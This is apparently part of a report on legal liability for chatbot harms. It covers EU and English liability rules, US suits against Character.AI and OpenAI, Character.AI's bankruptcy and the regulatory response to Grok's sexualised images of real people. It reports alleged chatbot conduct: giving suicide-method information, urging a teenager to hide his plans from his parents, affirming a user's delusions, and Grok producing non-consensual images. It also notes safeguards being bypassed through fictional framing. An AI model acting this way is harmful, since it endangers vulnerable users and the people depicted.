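To decide who is liable for a false statement, the taskforce asks who made it. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority will probably be liable, as Air Canada was. A provider that clearly labels answers as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed them is less likely to be liable. The same false sentence about refunds could therefore make an airline liable but not the provider of a general chatbot. That is reasonable if users can easily check the answer, but less so for medical advice, especially if the company advertises the chatbot as a source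 of it. According to Slaughter and May, courts should look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the answer itself.

Two of the taskforce's suggestions would help with the problem of many hands. If several parties each broke a duty and contributed to one injury, a court might hold a party liable for its material contribution, even if the injury could have happened without it. If a company failed to keep relevant records, the court could draw inferences in the injured person's favour.

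The taskforce also thinks a developer who issues updates to reduce risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could discourage developers from fixing faults, though A&O Shearman expects the greater risk of being sued over an unrepaired fault to outweigh this deterrent.

### Software as a product in the EU

Current English law applies liability without fault to AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a robot. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Lawyers will probably argue about what that date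 means for a chatbot whose developer replaces the model several times a year.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as the predictable behaviour of children. This makes it harder for a defendant to argue misuse when the user is a teenager. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that courts can still reduce or dismiss a claim if the injured person was partly responsible.

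Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something still under its control, such as an update or a failure to provide a necessary one. If a company retrains a harmless companion chatbot on users' chats and it becomes manipulative, the company cannot escape liability by showing that the original version was safe.

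One narrow defence still reflects Matthias's argument. The manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. Member states may exclude this defence.

The directive helps injured people obtain evidence. For example, a family might find chats suggesting that a chatbot had encouraged their son's suicide. The case could proceed as follows:

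1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as filter scores and test results, to the extent that this is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
4. If the company complies but the system is too complex for the family to prove its case without excessive difficulty, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The family must still show that what the court would presume is likely.
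5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. It is unclear whether harmful advice counts as a defect in software, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that inaccurate health advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. Chatbot companies will probably cite that ruling. But a court could reasonably treat a chatbot differently from a printed column, because its advice is produced by software that the company designed and tested, and is adapted to one person.

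### A school laptop in North Carolina

A lawsuit from November 2026 involves more parties than any of these rules was written to cover. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that parents in North Carolina are suing Google over their 13-year-old daughter's conversations with its AI. The complaint alleges that she used a laptop from her school to exchange thousands of messages with it, many about depression and methods of suicide. She often used AI Mode, a feature of Google Search. The conversations had been going on for months by the time the school told her parents. The complaint also alleges that Google added AI to its school products without giving parents and administrators fair warning. Google did not immediately respond to Love's request for comment.

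Google is both developer and deployer in this case, but the school decided which device the girl received. The table shows what each party could probably control, though the court has not yet established the facts.

| Party | Likely control | Limits on that control |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The model, its filters, the default settings and whether Search comes with AI | It does not supervise individual pupils |
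| School | The choice of laptop, the settings for pupils' accounts and supervision | It depends on what Google discloses and which settings Google offers |
| Parents | Rules at home and support for their daughter | They did not manage the school account and allegedly had no fair warning |
| Pupil | What she typed and whether she told anyone | She was 13, in distress and using a laptop from her school |

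The school's share of responsibility depends on facts that Love does not report, such as when staff first learned of the messages and whether they could have switched AI Mode off. If the school received alerts for months and ignored them, it knew about the messages and could have acted. If Google switched the feature on without telling the school, Google bears most of the responsibility.

In the week the suit became public, Google turned its AI tools off by default for school pupils, along with Google Search. Schools that turn Search back on have to accept the AI features too. Josh Golin of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, called this an attempt to "strong-arm schools". Although the decision now formally belongs to the school, Google should remain responsible for the consequences of combining the two, because schools cannot choose Search without a chatbot.

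### Control, knowledge and benefit

Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* predicts that liability in England will depend on who controlled the relevant risk, rather than on mere involvement. Control is a good basis for duties to prevent harm, because only someone who can change a system can make it safer. Asking who has control also helps to identify people who are responsible in name only. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe a human therapist who supervises several AI therapy conversations and has to step in when the system raises an alert. The therapist takes the blame if something goes wrong, but has little power to prevent it.

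Duties to warn should depend on what each party knows. A developer may know from its tests that safeguards weaken in long conversations, while a deployer that rents the model does not. The developer should then have to tell the deployer, and the deployer should have to tell the developer if its users encounter a new fault. But if these duties depended only on actual knowledge, companies would have a reason not to look for problems. The law should therefore also cover what a company would have known if it had tested and monitored its product properly.

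Who benefits from a chatbot matters most when nobody could reasonably have prevented the injury. A company that earns money from millions of conversations can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers, which an injured person cannot do. This is a common argument for liability without fault. Benefit is a poor basis for blame, however, because a profitable company may have been careful and a hobbyist's free chatbot may be dangerous.

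Under these principles, Google would be responsible in the school case for setting safe defaults and telling schools about new features. The school would be responsible for its settings and for acting on warnings. The parents' duties would begin when they learned of the problem, and the girl would have no duties whose breach could reduce a claim. Google would pay if she came to harm even though everyone had taken reasonable care.

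### Whether shared duties let everyone escape

Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that accountability has to cover the whole supply chain. A scheme they published with others in 2021 treated the team that built an application as the main actor. They now think this is inadequate, because the application may depend on a model that another company changes without notice. Under their new proposal, model developers, application developers and users each answer for their own contribution. Developers pass test results and safety guarantees down the chain, independent auditors check them, and contracts make them enforceable.

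Percy and d'Avila Garcez want this accountability to be continuous because systems that do well in tests before release can behave unpredictably afterwards. They say users should report faults and face consequences for deliberate misuse, such as getting around safeguards to run a scam. They deny that this shifts blame away from developers, who would still have to design systems that withstand misuse.

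One objection to sharing responsibility is that each party can blame the others. Aaronson and Moreno's *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) reports that Grok 4, when asked about the responsibilities of AI systems, produced a "shared responsibility model" that divided duties among developers, deployers and users. Grok's answer is not a statement of company policy, but xAI's website did not name anyone in charge of responsible AI, so a person with a complaint would have had no named contact.

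The law already handles compensation well through joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the liable parties. Suppose a court sets the damage at €100,000 and attributes 60% to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the user's own carelessness, so the user is entitled to €90,000. If each company owed only its own share and the deployer went bankrupt, the user would receive €60,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer must pay the whole €90,000 and then try to recover €30,000 from the deployer. The EU directive applies this rule when several companies are liable for the same damage, so the user does not have to work out each company's share before being paid.

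Prevention needs a different solution, because two companies can each assume that the other is watching for suicidal users. Contracts and regulators should assign each task to one party, with a named person in charge, and say who takes over if that party fails. Percy and d'Avila Garcez accept that their voluntary mechanisms could become fragmented, performative or captured by dominant companies. To avoid this, they call for credible tests, enough shared information, compatible incentives and institutions able to act on warnings. A small deployer can rarely obtain the information from a much larger developer by contract, so in practice a legislature or regulator would have to require the developer to provide it.

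## Lawsuits by people harmed

Americans who believe that a chatbot injured them or killed a relative mostly rely on state law on negligence and defective products, which judges developed for cars, medicines and machinery. The US has no equivalent of the EU's product liability directive. In October 2024, a bereaved mother in Florida brought the first widely reported suit over a death, against the company behind Character.AI. Dozens of people have since sued OpenAI.

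### What a plaintiff must prove

Most plaintiffs claim both negligence and product liability over the same events. To prove negligence, they must show a duty of care, carelessness and a resulting injury, much as in England. To prove product liability, they must show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. In many product liability claims, they do not have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

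A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks a warning. In California, a jury may find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Plaintiffs therefore often describe a safer chatbot the company could have built, such as one that refuses to discuss suicide methods even when the user presents the question as fiction. They must prove that each element of the claim is more likely true than not.

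The company usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. If the judge lets the suit proceed, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Either side can then ask the judge to rule without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

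OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and that he had suffered no loss. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on what Air Canada's chatbot wrote and could state how much money this had cost.

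### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, especially one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that the company had released an app that made children dependent on it and lacked adequate safeguards or warnings.

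Garcia also sued Google and the founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had left Google to start the company in 2021 and have since returned. Character.AI expressed its condolences and said it took safety seriously. Google said it had never been involved in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, mainly on free speech grounds. On 21 May 2025 she let most of it go ahead.

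| Issue | What Conway decided | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design, such as missing age checks, but not where it concerns ideas expressed in it | Whether the design was defective |
| Free speech | She was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that the chatbot's output is speech | Whether it is speech, and how far the law would then protect it |
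| Duty of care | Garcia had alleged enough for the negligence claim to continue | Whether the company was careless |
| Google | Claims that it supplied a component and assisted the company could continue | Whether it did either |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Nothing, unless an appeal court disagreed |
| Causation | The claims could continue on the facts Garcia alleged | Whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death |

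Conway ruled only that the company had not yet shown that chatbots have free speech protection, though some commentators read the decision as a ruling that they have none. Other judges do not have to follow her decision, because she sits on a trial court.

Garcia's case was due for trial in November 2026, but the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), Character.AI settled five cases, including hers. The parties did not disclose the terms, and no court will now answer the questions in the right-hand column for Sewell's case.

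### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including through awards of damages. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits by bereaved families against the makers of songs and games, including one over Ozzy Osbourne's "Suicide Solution". Character Technologies argued that a conversation with a chatbot deserves the same protection because its users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but found it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

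The best argument for protection is that people ask chatbots about politics, religion and medicine, so a government that could dictate the replies would have a great deal of power over what they learn, even if no human wrote the replies. The argument against is that a chatbot's replies are unlike a song, because a songwriter chooses the words and sells the same song to everyone. Nobody at Character.AI chose or approved what the chatbot wrote to Sewell, and it was responding to his messages alone. Protection would not have to be absolute, since courts award damages for defamation and fraud, which also consist of words.

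Conway's distinction between the design of an app and the ideas expressed in it works well for a missing age check. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot's declarations of love, which result from design choices but appear only in its words. Many of the cases will probably depend on whether courts treat a chatbot's words as design or as expression, because few of the families would have a claim without those words.

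Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a separate defence. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook, because the law forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A service loses this immunity for content it helped to create. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so Section 230 probably does not cover them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

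A company can claim immunity under Section 230 by arguing that its model learned from other people's text and only responds to what the user types. This argument is fairly good when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but poor when it invents dialogue as a user's romantic partner. Character.AI had a better case than most because its users write the character descriptions, but it did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit. OpenAI has listed the immunity among its defences against Adam Raine's parents. No American appeals court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers.

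### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after the death of their son, Adam. By their account, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started to confide suicidal thoughts in November. At first the chatbot encouraged him to think positively, but from January it allegedly gave him information about methods. The parents also allege that it helped him draft a farewell note and discouraged him several times from talking to them. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to hide it.

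According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's own classifiers flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. If these figures are right, even a very strict threshold would have caught those 23 messages, and the failure came after detection. The parents allege that OpenAI did nothing in response. They also claim that it had instructed the model to assume users had good intentions, and had removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, in order to keep people engaged.

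OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It said ChatGPT had pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. According to the company, Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had obtained information from a suicide website and another AI service, and had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said he got around ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to be developing a fictional character.

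The Raines do not deny that ChatGPT often advised Adam to seek help, but they argue that it also discouraged him from doing so. As with ChatGPT's refusals in the Tumbler Ridge case, how often it gave this advice matters less than what it wrote in between, especially in the last weeks of his life.

Many similar suits followed, including seven that two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers filed on a single day in November 2025. California's Judicial Council has since combined some of them, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, into a proceeding named ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that these suits all allege that GPT-4o was a defective product, and that one court in San Francisco will manage them up to trial.

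Because the suits are coordinated, OpenAI has to produce its launch tests for GPT-4o only once, and a single judge can rule on Section 230 for all the plaintiffs. Courts often try a few representative cases first in such proceedings, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the other cases are worth. Each family still has to prove that the defect caused its own loss. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. None of the suits against OpenAI over a suicide appears to have reached a verdict.

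### Misuse and suicide as a cause

OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to bypass its safeguards. In product liability, misuse is a strong defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager might present his questions as fiction. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT told Adam it could answer such questions for a story. The terms are also a weak defence because minors can usually withdraw from contracts, and the parents never agreed to these terms on their own behalf.

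A jury could still reduce the damages if it decided Adam was partly at fault, though many jurors would find it distasteful to blame him. Misuse will probably matter more in cases where an adult deliberately got around several refusals.

The oldest defence is that suicide is the dead person's own act, so anyone else's carelessness is not its legal cause. Courts in many states start from this rule but make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does, or where the defendant's conduct produced an impulse that the person could not resist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it owes people who tell its chatbot their troubles no greater duty than a pastor owes the people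 he counsels.

The comparison works for a chatbot that failed to do enough, but not for one that gave instructions and advised secrecy, as the Raines allege. Courts have accepted that encouragement can cause a suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The parallel is loose because she was a person whose intentions the court could judge, but the case undermines the claim that words can never be a legal cause of a suicide.

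Even when the law allows the claim, a family must show that the chatbot helped cause the harm. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor, though not necessarily the only one. Earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim, since someone who injures a vulnerable person is liable for that injury. But the family loses if the death would have happened anyway. The allegation that Adam wanted his family to stop him may therefore be the most important in the complaint, because if it is true, a different answer from ChatGPT might have led to his rescue.

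Causation may be easier to prove when a chatbot gave medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, a neurologist could explain the connection to a jury. OpenAI could still argue that she would have stopped taking the drug without ChatGPT's help.

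### When the victim was someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. That December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed Soelberg's delusion that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. A separate suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate is in a federal court in California. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards help.

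Adams never used ChatGPT, so nobody can accuse her of misusing it, and OpenAI's terms did not bind her. Soelberg's estate has neither advantage and must also deal with the fact that he killed someone. The federal judge must apply state law on negligence and defective products but is not part of the state's coordinated proceeding, so two courts could examine the same conversations and disagree about whether ChatGPT was defective.

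Plaintiffs who never used the chatbot have more difficulty showing that the company owed them a duty of care. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and the company replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the attack in Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had read the attacker's conversations.

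A person in danger may also ask a court to act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to block the account of an alleged stalker. Judges decide whether to grant such an order by weighing the danger against the burden on the company, without deciding who is liable. Closing one account takes OpenAI almost no effort, so it is among the easiest safeguards for a court to impose. But a stalker can easily open another account, and the victim first has to find out that the stalker is using ChatGPT.

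### What the suits have achieved

The most direct aim of these lawsuits is compensation, and the Character.AI families presumably received some. The amounts are secret, so it is hard for the next family to know whether an offer is fair. Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of the award, so they tend to choose cases with a death or a catastrophic injury and a chat log that supports the claim. People who were only misled or made more isolated by a chatbot will rarely find a lawyer.

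Much of what the public knows about Adam Raine's conversations comes from his parents' complaint. Unlike a post-mortem, discovery can force a company to hand over far more, such as launch tests and messages between managers, and can require witnesses to answer follow-up questions under oath. However, judges often let companies keep these documents confidential until trial, and a settlement can make that permanent. Garcia's case ended before a jury could hear the evidence.

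Discovery also exposes the families to scrutiny. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests "despicable". A company that disputes the cause of a suicide needs to learn about the rest of the person's life, and some of these people may know things that help its defence. But requesting a list of everyone who attended is a very broad way to find them, and other parents may decide not to sue if they expect the same treatment.

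Companies have changed their products after being sued. Egypt Independent reports that Character.AI added pop-up messages pointing to mental health resources and later barred minors from open-ended chats. OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced these changes, but both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, and no court had ordered any of the changes.

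Besides damages, the Raines have asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and regular audits by an independent monitor. Such an order would be much stronger than a company's promise, since disobeying it is contempt of court. But judges are not experts in chatbot design, and an order that suits GPT-4o may make little sense for its successors. Ending conversations automatically may also drive away people in crisis, as any strict filter may. An order that required regular testing and reports to the court would stay useful longer than one that prescribed a particular filter.

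Delay weakens all of these remedies. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement, which was quick for American litigation because there was no trial or appeal. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, the same month that the Raines sued over it. By the time a jury decides whether GPT-4o was defective, the model will be several generations old, although companies would still learn from the verdict what they risk by launching the next one carelessly.

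### What bankruptcy does to the claims

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debts and blamed high development costs.

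The company would have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits. *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that staff and computing cost far more than the company earned from advertising and subscriptions, and that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about $100 million a year. It had also lost its founders to Google.

Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. For someone with a claim, it works roughly like this:

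1. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Suits against others, such as Google, can normally continue.
2. The injured person files a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline.
3. If the company disputes a claim for injury or death, the claimant can still have an ordinary federal court try it.
4. Lenders with security over the company's assets come first in line for them, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and certain debts such as wages and taxes. Injured people usually come after these, alongside unpaid suppliers.

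If $15 million remains for ordinary creditors whose valid claims total $60 million, each receives 25 cents on the dollar, so a family that a jury awarded $4 million gets $1 million. Any part of the January settlements that Character.AI had neither paid nor secured by 12 October would probably be reduced in the same way. Google also took part in those settlements, which may have protected the families.

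A good argument for this system is that, without it, the first plaintiffs to win could empty the company's accounts and leave nothing for a child whose parents discovered the chats later. A supervised sale of a working app also usually raises more money than shutting it down and selling the servers.

Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would be liable for harm the chatbots cause under its ownership, but generally not for earlier harm. People harmed before the sale would have to seek compensation from the proceeds.

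This is harsh for people who do not yet know they have a claim. After General Motors' bankruptcy, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the new company could not use such a sale to block drivers' claims over faulty ignition switches if the drivers had not received proper notice. Parents who find their child's conversations in 2027 might make a similar argument. The Delaware court is in a different circuit, so it would not have to follow the 2016 ruling.

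### Disney's licence and the sale of the app

Stenlund reports that before the filing, Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the former chief executive, and that it expects to pay them $180 million in total over three years. Disney then offered $20 million for a perpetual licence to Character.AI's technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so others can use the technology too, and it doesn't cover the app or users' chats. Disney was the "stalking horse", the opening bidder whose price others have to beat.

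Representatives of 41 states objected that the process favoured Disney and that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog also objected. Disney would pay nine times as much to the staff as to the company, and the company's creditors, including any injured families, have a claim only on the company's share. But employees may work for whomever they like, and their old employer's creditors have no claim on their future pay. Disney's deal also provided former employees to keep the platform running during the bankruptcy, according to Egypt Independent.

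At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon let the sale process go ahead despite the objections. He did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, and the court may consider these separately later. The releases matter to creditors because they can remove a possible source of money. For example, if a court found that part of the $180 million was really payment for the business, creditors might try to recover it, but a broad enough release could prevent them.

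In late November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to Character.AI's sale of users' conversations. According to a press release from California's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The data also included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, complaining that the company was offering children's "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" to the highest bidder.

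Character.AI replied when it announced the results of the auction on 2 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied selling data to a data buyer. It said that users' information would move with the app so that they could keep their characters and chats, but that no accounts or data of under-18s would go to the new owner. This is a substantial concession, but it protects only the children Character.AI has identified as under 18. The data of a fourteen-year-old who signed up as an adult would presumably move with the adults' data.

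The promise could also leave parents who sue later without evidence. If the minors' conversations stay with a company that is selling everything and closing down, they may be lost unless someone keeps them. The court could order a custodian to preserve them under seal and release an account's records only to the user, the family or a court.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the app with an offer of more than $32 million. The bidder is backed by the investment fund Octave Fund I, and $24.7 million of its offer is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together with Disney's $20 million, the sales would raise more than $52 million, but creditors would get less than that. If the company kept losing money at its earlier rate, it would use up $21 million to $24 million between the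 filing and the end of December, although it has far fewer employees to pay since Disney hired most of them.

As of 3 December, Shannon had not approved either sale. He had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app instead. Character.AI's current chief executive, Colin Adams, called the auction a success for "all of our stakeholders". Whether the families with claims benefit will depend on how much money is left when it is their turn to be paid.

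## Action by regulators and state attorneys general

Character.AI's bankruptcy halted most private lawsuits against the company, but American bankruptcy law still lets states enforce their consumer laws against it. To collect any money, however, a state has to join the other creditors. Public authorities can also act when nobody has sued, or when many people have each suffered a harm too small to sue over. Most authorities that have acted against chatbots used laws on data protection, online safety, consumer fraud or crime, which legislators wrote with other products in mind.

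### What authorities can compel

Investigations usually start with requests for information. In Britain the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can make these requests legally binding. Companies must answer accurately, completely and on time or expect a fine (Ofcom, 2026). In September Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request (Ofcom, 2026). Meta, X and TikTok went to court over Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation and lost, because they could not show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

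An authority can issue an emergency order before deciding whether a company broke the law, so it has to show that waiting would be dangerous. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, the European Commission can order interim measures if users face a risk of serious damage.

Fines can be very large but tend to come late. Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened its first DSA investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, for breaches unrelated to Grok. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies only in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

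| Power | What it can compel | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Documents, data and answers | Days or weeks |
| Emergency order | A halt to all or part of a service during the investigation | Days |
| Blocking | Internet providers cut off access in one country | Days if a ministry can order it, longer if a court must |
| Fine | Payment, often with an order to change the product | Months or years |
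| Consumer-protection suit | Changes to the product or its advertising, penalties, sometimes refunds | Usually years, though a court can grant a temporary order sooner |
| Criminal investigation | Searches and seizures; punishment after a conviction | A search within days or weeks, a verdict after years |

### Grok's images of real people

In 2025, users of X, which belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, found they could reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini" and xAI's chatbot Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Most of the targets were women and girls who had not consented.

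The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material. The campaign group extrapolated that number from a sample of images that appeared to show children, so "at least" is too confident, though even a far lower number would be alarming.

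| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Journalists report that Grok removes women's clothes from photos on request |
| Late December 2025 | Such requests become a trend on X |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok |
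| 9 January | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January to 1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restore access, in that order |
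| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X |
| 3 February | French investigators search X's Paris offices; Britain's data protection authority opens investigations of X and xAI |
| 6 May | Paris prosecutors open a judicial investigation |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok broke privacy law |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 3 December | The European Commission has still not reached a decision |

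X responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That is fair to users but leaves out the company's role, because its own system made and posted the pictures rather than X just hosting what someone else had made. Elon Musk said on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, "literally zero".

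### Which measures changed Grok

X first restricted the feature to paying users on the day Ofcom's deadline expired. It had replied to Ofcom in time, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. The restriction achieved little, because non-paying users could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app. The broader ban of 14 January came after two countries blocked Grok, Britain's prime minister mentioned banning X, and Ofcom opened its investigation. The dates do not show which of these mattered most.

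The blocks that followed are more clearly linked to specific changes. The Philippines restored access after five days, once xAI had committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia did so after 12 days, when X announced additional safeguards, and Indonesia after about three weeks. A government can block a chatbot without first proving a breach in court, and the company loses users every day until it offers changes. Requests that carried no penalty were less effective. Japan's government formally asked X for improvements on 9 January under an AI law that has no penalties, and had received no answer a week later.

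These actions did not completely stop the images. In late January reporters found that verified users of X could still undress people in photos, and in June Grok was still producing and hosting sexual deepfakes. The three governments had lifted their blocks because of the company's assurances. A better condition for restoring access would have been a test of the safeguards by each government's own staff, repeated a month later.

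In February, Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok using accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October, it had found that accounts that had not proved their age could sometimes access pornography behind X's age checks, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, so the investigation has already changed the product without a fine. However, Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led it to investigate.

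After that fix, Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children and concentrated on whether X had protected people from illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before deciding. Ofcom warned in February that such cases typically take months.

### The European and French investigations

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create, and must send the Commission a separate report before introducing a feature that critically changes those risks. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one rates the spread of child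 sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If she is right that Grok is part of X's service or a related system, X left out a feature that millions of its users could see.

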